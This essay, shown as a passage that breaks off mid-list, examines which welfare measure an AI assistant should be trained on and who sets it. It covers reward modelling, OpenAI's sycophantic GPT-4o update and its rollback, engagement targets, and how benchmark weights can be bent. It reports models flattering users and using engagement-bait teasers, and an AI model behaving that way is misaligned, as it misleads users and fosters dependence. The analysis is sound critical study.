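# Which measure of a user's welfare an AI assistant should optimize, and who should set it

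## What does it mean to optimize a person's welfare?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The deployer, meaning the company that offers the assistant to users, trains it by scoring sample answers according to some rule and adjusting the program so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Optimizing an assistant means raising this score. Optimizing it for a person's welfare means using a score that represents how well that person's life goes, and somebody has to decide what goes into that score.

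Users give assistants many chances to affect their lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found that in roughly 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 12% were about relationships. One user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy.

Such a user might ask an assistant late at night, for the fifth time this week, for reassurance that someone they are dating is still interested. They have nothing new to go on except a short message that came after a long gap. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) discuss nearly the same case in *Position*. They imagine the assistant answering "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it", and see nothing wrong with saying this once. Over weeks, though, such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and a test that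 evaluates one answer at a time will never detect that.

A user's fifth request for reassurance is more worrying than the first, because the requests can become a loop. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* describes how this happens: distress prompts a request for reassurance, the reassurance brings relief, and the relief makes another request more likely. An app will keep answering long after a friend would have tired of it. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, reports on a real patient similar to the late-night user. She was in her mid-20s, had an anxiety disorder and depression, and uploaded screenshots of a text conversation to ask ChatGPT whether a new partner was losing interest. She felt more confident in the short term but trusted her own judgment less in the long term. This is only one patient, who had doubted herself long before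 she used a chatbot, and Armstrong does not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

Whether the comforting reply is good for the user depends partly on what happens over the next few months. It also depends on what "good for" means, which philosophers have never agreed on.

### Three accounts of welfare

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life goes for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* narrows this to what is ultimately good for a person, not merely good as a means. Money doesn't count, since it is good only for what it brings. Health is at most one part of welfare, although people tend to mean health when they talk about "well-being". Welfare also differs from moral goodness, since a gift to charity can be morally good whether or not it makes the giver's own life go better. One can assess welfare at a moment or across a whole life, and someone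 can have a bad evening in a good life. The difference matters a good deal when the assistant sees only that evening.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three kinds that most philosophers still use.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a difficult case for hedonists. It would give a person, for the rest of their life, whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, and they would never know they were on it. Many people would refuse to plug in, seemingly for their own sake, which is odd if experience is all that matters. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, so the reluctance may be a useful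 habit of mind and poor evidence about welfare.

On desire accounts, a person is better off the more they get what they want. Economists adopted this view because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasures. It also explains why the experience machine wouldn't give people everything they want, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get that by hallucinating one. Parfit raises a problem for this view by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning, with ample supplies for life. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, getting someone addicted to this drug would make them better off.

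The remaining accounts, objective list theories, hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bads include being manipulated or deceived. One objection is that people can have the goods and get nothing out of them. Suppose a contented hermit's kindly neighbours insist on befriending him. If friendship is on the list, his life has improved, though he neither enjoys the visits nor wants them. Critics call this élitist. Some theorists respond by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

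The three accounts usually lead to much the same recommendations, because people tend to want what they enjoy, and to enjoy friendship and knowledge. They differ on the late-night question if the other person has in fact lost interest. For a hedonist, false comfort harms the user only if it leads to pain later. For a desire theorist, it depends on whether the user wants to feel secure or wants the truth. On Parfit's sample list, being deceived is bad for the user either way.

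### From an account to an objective

Nobody can train a program directly on a view of welfare such as hedonism. Several steps lie between the view and the score that training raises, and talk of "optimizing for well-being" tends to blur them. Four terms help distinguish them. An *account* is a view of what welfare is. An *aspect* is the part of welfare someone chooses to measure. An *indicator* is the observable thing that stands for that aspect. An *objective* is the score that training actually raises.

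Suppose a deployer wants to do well by the late-night user and chooses hedonism as its account of welfare. Whether the other person really is interested then matters only through the pleasure or pain it brings. The deployer can't measure every pleasure and pain, so it picks one aspect, worry about the relationship, which leaves out the fun of the dates and the lost sleep. As an indicator, it asks users at the end of a conversation to rate their worry from 0 to 10. This misses any worry they feel the next day, and every user who closes the app without answering. Since few users answer, engineers build a second model that predicts the rating from the text of the conversation, and they make lowering that prediction the assistant's training objective. This objective misses any feeling that leaves no trace in the text, and the assistant can score well by steering the conversation towards words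 that the second model associates with calm. Each of these steps is defensible, but together they leave the assistant optimizing a prediction of how worried users would say they are when a conversation ends.

The first three of these words loosely follow a scheme that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring contested things like democracy and ideology. They separate the broad cloud of meanings around a concept from an explicit definition of it, and both from the instruments and the measurements those produce. (Their subject is how to evaluate AI systems, so the scheme ends with a measurement. Training adds the objective.)

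Their main reason for the separation is practical. Users, policymakers and members of affected groups can join arguments about the definition, but once a company has written the same choices into scoring rules and code, hardly anyone outside machine learning can examine them. Another danger is that people may mistake a good answer to the technical question for an answer to the question of definition. A company may have excellent statistics on the reliability of its 0-to-10 scale and never have to explain why it chose to measure worry, or why it asks tonight and not in March.

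Turning an indicator into an objective also favours measures that produce plentiful data. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem. If a user reports in three months that they regret how they handled the relationship, that one number has to be spread over perhaps a hundred replies, and most of what happened in those months had nothing to do with the assistant. A thumbs-up arrives straight away and applies to a single reply. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers, similarly notes that time on a site is very easy to measure, while the quality of someone's relationships is hard to measure, especially from inside one app. The essay gives up on finding the right theory of well-being and argues that imperfect measures will do, provided nobody mistakes the measure for well-being itself. That seems right as far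 as it goes, but training optimizes the measure even where it differs from well-being.

### How an assistant comes to have an objective

Training starts from a model that has learnt to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two steps. The company first tunes the model on ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely.

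The ratings have to come from somewhere, and one standard source is people's choices between answers. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second program that learns to predict those choices by giving every reply a score *r*. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

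If the two replies have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them, and if A scores one point higher, about 73% should pick A. The reward model then scores replies in place of the raters, because it can score millions of them, far more than people could. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, describes this substitution as the key idea of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

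The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score wouldn't change the predictions. A score can therefore rank one reply as better liked than another, but it doesn't measure whether either did the user any good. The people choosing between replies also may not be the users. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, companies rely mainly on groups of raters and use the average of their ratings to guide the assistant. A rater who reads the late-night message sees one question and two replies, and won't know that this is the fifth time unless the earlier chats are included.

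Companies also write down how they want the assistant to behave, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic invented scenarios and had Claude write two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the answers by how well they followed the constitution, so this step relied on a model's reading of the company's text rather than on users' approval.

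Before deciding whether to release a model, OpenAI runs it through prepared tests, has experienced staff chat with it, and checks its safety. Finally, it runs an A/B test, trying the model on a small number of real users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had done well on an A/B test, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days of release because it flattered people. An A/B test doesn't change the model itself, but it helps select which model the public gets, so whatever the test measures is part of what the company optimizes.

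The objective, then, is rarely one formula. OpenAI says it weighs several factors when choosing reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. Someone at the company sets the relative weights, which OpenAI says shape the model's behaviour.

### One question, several best replies

Back to the user, who is still waiting. What the best reply is depends on the measure.

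If the measure is approval, the best reply is whichever gets a thumbs-up tonight, probably some version of "they're just busy". If the measure is engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, the best reply is slightly different. It soothes the user but leaves the matter open, perhaps with an offer to look at the next message too. A reply that helped the user stop needing to ask would score badly on engagement.

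Preference satisfaction is complicated because a user's preferences can conflict. A user who asks for reassurance for the fifth time may also want, when calmer, to stop needing it. An assistant that optimizes for the current request would offer comfort, while one that optimizes for the calmer preference would kindly mention that the user has now asked five times.

What self-reported well-being rewards depends almost entirely on when the user is asked. Asking about mood right after the chat will again reward comfort. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups days or weeks later, and they suggest training on whole conversations, preferring those that end in less regret to those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". By that standard, the best reply might encourage the user to ask the other person directly. Nobody yet knows which single reply, if any, changes a person's satisfaction with life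 three months later.

Health economists would instead use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If proper help with anxiety raised the user's weight from 0.85 to 0.90 for a year (these numbers are invented), the gain would be 0.05 QALYs, and the best reply would be the one that made that help most likely. If the user is nervous but not ill, no reply changes their state of health, so every reply scores the same, including the flattering ones. A capability measure concerns what a person has a real opportunity to do or be. By that measure, the best reply would leave the user more able to raise the subject with the other person, or to go to sleep without knowing.

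Which measure a company should train its assistant on is a separate question from who should have the authority to choose that measure and change it later. Knowing what is really good for people would not by itself give whoever runs the assistant the authority to pursue it, because a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A person can hold a thoroughly elitist view of the good life and also believe that nobody may interfere with anyone else's life. Anderson and colleagues think that next-turn approval is a poor measure for people like the late-night user, but they still want the alternative to be a mode that users choose for themselves and can overrule.

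Even if research proved that the fifth reassurance leaves this user worse off, that would not help settle whether the company may withhold it from an adult who asks for it. Giving users the final say also would not make them right about what is good for them.

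## What are today's assistants optimized for?

A company's aims for its assistant show up in the signals it trains on, the standards it writes for the assistant's behaviour, and the business figures its managers watch. These can conflict, as they did over one ChatGPT update in April 2025. OpenAI published two explanations of what happened, and more than 40 current and former employees talked to reporters, so outsiders can follow the decision fairly closely.

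### The GPT-4o update

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces OpenAI's interest in return visits to early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI.

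That month, engineers built many new versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They ran A/B tests with some of the public on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model by talking to it had doubts, and the company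 released it anyway because the users in the test liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March, which took about a day. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

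In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained more fully that engineers had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

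A modest change of weights can make training favor flattery even if nobody decides to reward it. Suppose training uses a weighted average of the two signals. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.63. With 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.65.

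None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one that did in 2022. The A/B test could not catch the problem, because users who enjoyed the flattery counted in HH's favour. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when the A/B results look good. This promise matters most because it would have stopped HH. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure it.

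### "Useful enough to come back to"

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) publicly set out the company's aims. OpenAI says it doesn't want to measure success by time spent or clicks. It cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It tells users that "our goals are aligned with yours", since people who find ChatGPT helpful will want more from it and stay subscribed.

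Written out with the missing step, the argument goes something like this:

1. If ChatGPT helps people, they will tend to come back, and some will subscribe.
2. If people come back, ChatGPT has probably helped them.
3. OpenAI gains when people come back and subscribe.
4. So OpenAI gains by helping people, and its goals are aligned with theirs.

OpenAI gives a reason for claim 1, that people who are helped come back, but uses return visits as though it had established claim 2, that people who come back have been helped. Smokers keep returning to a tobacconist even though smoking harms them. Claim 1 also has exceptions, because someone who gets excellent help with a divorce form may never need the product again. Claim 4 doesn't follow from the lines above it unless there is also no easier way to bring people back than helping them.

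One could defend the argument by treating return as evidence of help rather than proof. Suppose, in another invented example, that ChatGPT helps 50 users out of 100, and that 60% of those come back, against 30% of the others. Then 45 people come back, and two thirds of them got help, so a returning user is more likely to have been helped than a random one. Now suppose the company releases a more flattering version that helps the same 50 users but brings back 50% of the others. The number who return rises from 45 to 55, or 22%, though no more people got help. So return can be decent evidence that a product is useful and still be poor evidence that one version is more useful than another, which is the comparison an A/B test makes.

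HH looks like a real case of this. Its users were more likely to come back daily, but OpenAI concluded that releasing it was a mistake. If the flattery would have worn thin, as it might have given how quickly some users came to hate HH, then the right measure was return over six months rather than daily return during a pre-launch test. But OpenAI had to decide whether to release HH long before six-month figures would have been available.

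For some uses, a user's return is good evidence that the assistant helped. A programmer who comes back every morning because yesterday's code ran has checked the result outside the chat, and could have switched to a competitor if it had failed. Return is much weaker evidence when users can't check the result. One of OpenAI's examples is a person who wants to understand their lab results. If ChatGPT explains them clearly but wrongly, that person may well come back with the next set.

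The late-night user who asks for the fifth time whether someone is still interested is a harder case, because relief from one answer helps bring about the next visit. If the assistant persuaded this user to raise the subject with the other person, and the worrying stopped, there would be one fewer daily user. OpenAI accepts that less time spent with the assistant can be better, but it doesn't say the same about fewer visits. It also groups daily, weekly and monthly return together, although they reflect different habits. Someone who comes back once a month to sort out their accounts is probably getting something done, while daily users include both the programmer and the anxious user. Asking whether people did what they came for doesn't distinguish those two, since the anxious user came for reassurance and got it.

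Research on sycophancy gives some reason to think that such cases go beyond one anxious user. Anderson and colleagues review work showing that models endorse questionable ways of framing a situation far more often than people do. They also cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models reduce users' intentions to act for other people's good and increase their dependence on the system. If that is right, the same behaviour can make people treat each other worse and make them more likely to return, and a company that measured only whether users return would count it as an improvement.

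In a study OpenAI ran with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although that doesn't establish which caused which. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Others at OpenAI distrusted its findings, objecting to the small sample and a lack of rigour in the design. OpenAI didn't use the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared. It introduced the reminders on the day of the August statement.

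Paying for an assistant every month is somewhat stronger evidence that it helps someone than merely opening an app. A flat fee also gives the company little reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue. The company needs people not to cancel, but they may keep paying because they feel unable to do without the product. When Replika, an AI companion app that once ran on OpenAI's technology, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. The companions may have helped them, but their willingness to pay wouldn't show whether they did.

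The argument that people will subscribe to an assistant that helps them would not apply to one funded by advertising. Advertisers are the paying customers of such a service, and it earns money from an extra visit whether or not the visitor would have paid for it. A company that relied on advertising would therefore need another argument that its goals match its users'.

### A safer model and a "Code Orange"

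In August 2025 OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users, however, found GPT-5 cold and felt as if they had lost a friend.

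By mid-October Altman was saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could now pick a personality for it, such as "candid" or "quirky". That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four of them told the Times he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

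Nobody has reported that the 5% goal became a reward signal, and a company can gain daily users by fixing bugs or launching in new countries. The goal therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to be habit-forming. It could still affect the model through A/B tests, if OpenAI makes many small updates and keeps the ones that raise daily use. The memo also matters because Turley treated the new model's weaker hold on users as a problem to fix, even though, by OpenAI's own account, some of the old model's hold had come from flattery.

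OpenAI has continued to remove some habits of this kind. Its *Model Release Notes* record that it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and, a month later, updated a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Such a teaser adds nothing to the answer and is an obvious way to get the user to send another message. OpenAI didn't explain how the model had picked up the habit.

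### What the companies have written down

In October 2025, OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and added a section on human relationships to its Model Spec. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the assistant from any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. In one example, a user feels like giving up on all their friends. The assistant should suggest telling the friends how the user feels, rather than agree that people let you down and offer itself as the alternative.

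The rule's wording fits the late-night user badly, since this person is, if anything, too preoccupied with another human being. The release notes say the rule is meant to discourage emotional reliance on the assistant as well as isolation, and this broader purpose does fit. Most of the Model Spec is more permissive. OpenAI says it wants to maximize users' autonomy and avoid paternalism, so it makes as many rules as it can into defaults that users can override. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

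*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as to what the user wants now, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude of the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and can rely on Claude for that. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

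OpenAI rules out one kind of relationship regardless of what the user thinks of it, while Anthropic's test depends on what the individual user would think after reflection. Anthropic's test is more flexible and probably works better for the late-night user, since few people would, on reflection, endorse asking the same question every night. But Claude has to guess what the user would think, usually from a single conversation, and nobody can easily check the guess.

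Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and they observe that we return to such friends because they add value to our lives, not out of compulsion. OpenAI's August argument doesn't make this distinction. A count of visits mixes the two kinds of return, and Claude's constitution gives no method for separating them. The constitution also expresses the hope that people will leave their interactions with Claude "feeling better off", which is a weak standard if measured as the chat ends, since plenty of HH's users would presumably have said they felt better off.

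How much such documents matter depends on how companies use them. Anthropic has had a copy of Claude grade training answers against the constitution, so its wording can affect the reward quite directly. Both companies warn that their models don't fully follow the documents. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had no test for it and went ahead because the update did well in a live test.

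In the October 2025 version, under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI tells the assistant not to pursue revenue or try to sell upgrades for their own sake. If a user on the free plan is short of money and mainly wants quick coding hints, the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. This is a good rule, but it binds only the assistant. The people who choose between candidate assistants can still look at return visits, so HH could be chosen because users came back to it, even if it had no goal of bringing them back.

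OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec section more broadly, as a commitment about the company's own intentions to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Since the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI has added principles for under-18s in December 2025 and further guidance in August 2026 on how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

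A commitment about what the company optimizes for is worth more than a rule for the assistant alone, because it also covers the choice between candidates. But someone has to decide which hours on the site are "non-beneficial". If OpenAI judged this by whether people come back, as its August argument would allow, then time spent by users who return for flattery would count as beneficial, and the commitment would not exclude it.

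## How can a welfare measure be bent to serve whoever sets it?

Any company that promises to serve its users' welfare has to choose how to measure it, just as OpenAI has to decide which time on its site is "non-beneficial". Some measures will suit the company better than others.

A company may pick a stand-in for welfare in good faith, only for the assistant to learn to raise the stand-in without doing people any good. This is an honest proxy failure. In a self-serving redefinition, the company chooses or changes what the measure counts so that it rewards what benefits the company. The GPT-4o update looks like an honest failure, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

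Outsiders often can't tell whether a deployer changed its welfare measure to fix a defect or to serve itself. Suppose a deployer has been asking users, three months after a conversation, whether they regret how it went, and drops the question because only 4% of people answer. Such a low response rate is a real defect, and a careful statistician might drop the question too. But if the question was also the only part of the score on which heavy users did badly, the deployer could have dropped it for that reason and still truthfully published the same announcement about the response rate.

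A company may choose a welfare measure that serves its own interests partly out of convenience, because the data it can collect most cheaply, such as return visits and thumbs-up, are mostly data it already collects to run the business. The choice need not be cynical. A team may try four reasonable measures, keep the one on which its product does best, and sincerely think it has found the most informative one, while outsiders never see the other three.

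The company's good intentions don't make the user any better off. But motive matters a good deal for fixing the problem, because a company that made an honest mistake will probably want to correct it, while one that profits from the mistake has a reason to defend it.

### Where interest can enter

A deployer that wants to report what its assistant does for lonely people has to make at least seven choices, each with several defensible options.

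The company must decide which aspect of welfare counts, such as feeling less lonely or having friends. Talking to an assistant every night may well reduce the feeling of loneliness, but it might get in the way of having friends. The company can truthfully say that it can't see its users' friendships, and leave friendship out for that reason. The choice can also build in values without anyone intending it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system designed to encourage flourishing can contain hidden beliefs about how to live, push users towards them and justify the push as benevolent. The paper's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from inside the companies.

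The company can also bend the measure through its choice of indicator. If it asks people how lonely they feel, their answers will depend on the wording and on who asks. People will probably give more favorable answers to the assistant at the end of a warm conversation than to a university.

The company also has to decide whose answers to count. Say 1,000 lonely people start using the assistant. After three months, 600 are still using it and have gained one point on a ten-point scale, while 400 have given up and lost two points. A survey of current users shows a gain of one point. A survey of everyone who started shows an average loss of 0.2. Companies normally survey current users, since they have no easy way of reaching people who have left.

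The result depends on how long welfare is measured, as it does with the late-night user's requests for reassurance, and the company can also choose when to start measuring. If it starts after the first month, most of the people who hated the product will have left and won't be counted.

Whoever sets the measure can also bend it by choosing the comparison. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a month later whatever they did, so comparing users with their own past selves will make almost any product look good. Comparing them with similar people who didn't use the assistant is much fairer, but it takes longer, costs more and might give an unfavorable result.

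If the company measures several things, it must decide how to weight them and which results to publish. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and the company tracks ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that publishes only its good news can then accurately report a significant improvement that the assistant did not cause.

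### The same scores, a different winner

Changing the weights in a welfare measure can reverse its result even when the observations stay the same. In this invented example, a company has scored two assistants on three things.

| | Satisfaction | Autonomy | Social connection | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
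| Assistant B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Assistant A satisfies users more, while assistant B better supports their autonomy and social connection. If autonomy and social connection share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher overall when satisfaction gets more than 0.4 of the total weight, and B scores higher when it gets less. No fact about the assistants determines which side of 0.4 is right, so someone who has already seen the scores and would rather release A can argue for a weight above 0.4.

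Publishing the weights doesn't entirely solve this. Suppose the company announces weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, under which B wins by 0.705 to 0.655. It then decides that nobody ever gives a satisfaction score below 0.5, and stretches the scale so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. This lowers A's satisfaction score to 0.8 and B's to 0.2. The weights haven't changed, but A now wins by 0.625 to 0.585.

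A milder form of this happens in a real benchmark. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the MIT Media Lab, lists 809 behaviours that an assistant should show or avoid, taken from 26 smaller benchmarks. A simulated user talked to each of ten models for up to six turns, trying to make it fail, and another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

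The main ranking gives every conversation equal weight, so two of the 26 sources, a Stanford list of harms and a child-safety benchmark named KORA, make up just over half of the harm-avoidance score because they supply 183 of the 349 harmful behaviours. When the researchers gave each source equal weight instead, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from second to fourth at avoiding harm, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. On helpful behaviour, leaving out either the Stanford list or KORA swapped the top two models, though only 0.2 percentage points had separated them.

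Changing the weights has a limited effect. Under both weightings, GPT-5.6 Terra came first at avoiding harm and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last. Weights can decide between models with different strengths, like A and B, but they can't put a model ahead if it is worse at nearly everything. A company has far more room to make its model look good by choosing a single benchmark. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of ten for helpful behaviour overall but first on a measure of support for creativity, so its maker could truthfully advertise a first place.

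A company that compiled its own list could also leave items off. On one ImpactBench item, models avoided messages that might draw the user into further interaction only 1.7% of the time. These are stress tests, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but a deployer with a target for daily users might consider such an item unimportant. Whoever sets the measure also chooses how to present the scores. The project publishes letter grades on an "AI Nutrition Label", where Luna's 0.71 is a B− and Sonnet's 0.69 a C+.

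Archiwaranguprok and colleagues are open about most of this. They publish the alternative weightings, let readers trace a score to the conversations behind it, and say that passing a test of support for autonomy doesn't show that anyone became more autonomous. They also had to use somebody's model as the judge and chose Luna, which therefore graded its own conversations along with other models'. Outside experts checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched Luna's in 83.3% of cases.

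### A list of goods and its makers

Someone has to choose what a welfare measure includes before anyone can argue about the weights. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, one of the sources that ImpactBench later drew on. It scores models on character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. All of these except faith come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He regarded a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family or work, but not as one of its main components.

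A company named Gloo developed the benchmark with another firm, Valkyrie Intelligence. Albertson (2026) reports in *Faith Tech* that Gloo's main customers are churches, faith-based universities and nonprofits. To justify adding faith, the paper cites Barna Group research that found people with an active church community tend to flourish more. Gloo has a strategic investment in Barna, according to CBINEWS's *Pat Gelsinger掌舵Gloo，引领信仰组织迈入AI时代* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the company. When Gloo later announced a Christian version of the benchmark, it invited readers to see how Gloo's own models perform.

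General-purpose models do worst on faith, averaging 35 out of 100 against 60 overall. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models, got 74% of the factual questions about world religions right, but scored only 43 on open questions about faith and 25 for its answers on other subjects where the judging model rated faith as relevant. The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. o3 scores 72 overall, but the same formula gives 78 when faith is left out.

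The company sells AI to churches, and it may have added the faith category to make its competitors look bad. But many religious people think faith is part of a good life, and leaving it out would also have been a value judgement. Removing faith leaves the top three models in the same order, so including it makes them all look worse without favouring one over another. The company's motive is hard to establish from outside, but anyone can check the effect by removing the category and recalculating, because Hilliard and colleagues say which dimension they added and publish the scores.

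Other features of the benchmark look more like matters of convenience. Part of the health score comes from exam questions on anatomy, professional medicine and nutrition, although a model can answer anatomy questions correctly and still give terrible advice about drinking. According to the paper, the mix of questions mainly reflects which datasets were available. The paper also sets a pass mark of 90, which it calls "somewhat arbitrary" and which no model reached.

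### Rewarding only what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a version of this problem in their 1991 paper on "multitask" incentives, in which a principal wants work done and an agent does it. For example, a teacher should both prepare children for tests and make them curious, but a school can measure test results and not curiosity.

Suppose an hour of test practice takes the teacher the same effort as an hour spent encouraging curiosity, and the teacher likes the job enough to put in a reasonable day without a bonus. On a flat salary, the teacher has no financial reason to neglect either task. If the school adds a bonus for test results, the teacher can earn more without extra effort by moving hours from curiosity to test practice, so even a small bonus can lead the teacher to drop curiosity entirely. If children need both, the school does best with no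 bonus.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If doing well in tests made children more curious, a bonus for test scores could help with both. Some of an assistant's goals also go together, since a correct answer is often a satisfying one, but others compete. When the late-night user asks for reassurance again, a reply that soothes them completely leaves little room for pointing out that they have now asked five times.

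*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the design of reward functions for AI as closely related to this problem in economics. An important difference is who chooses the measure. Holmström and Milgrom's principal chooses the bonus and suffers if it is a bad one, so it has a strong incentive to choose well. A deployer is supposed to work for the user, which makes it more like the teacher, but it also chooses the score by which people judge its work.

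In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about AI systems whose objectives omit some of what matters to a person. The person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so these can't all increase at once. The person gives the system a score that depends on only some of the features, and the system raises that score as far as it can. Under the theorem's conditions, the system eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, however low. This holds whichever features the score leaves out.

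The conditions are fairly demanding:

- The omitted features must be able to get bad enough. If the worst that can happen to a feature is mild, so is the damage.
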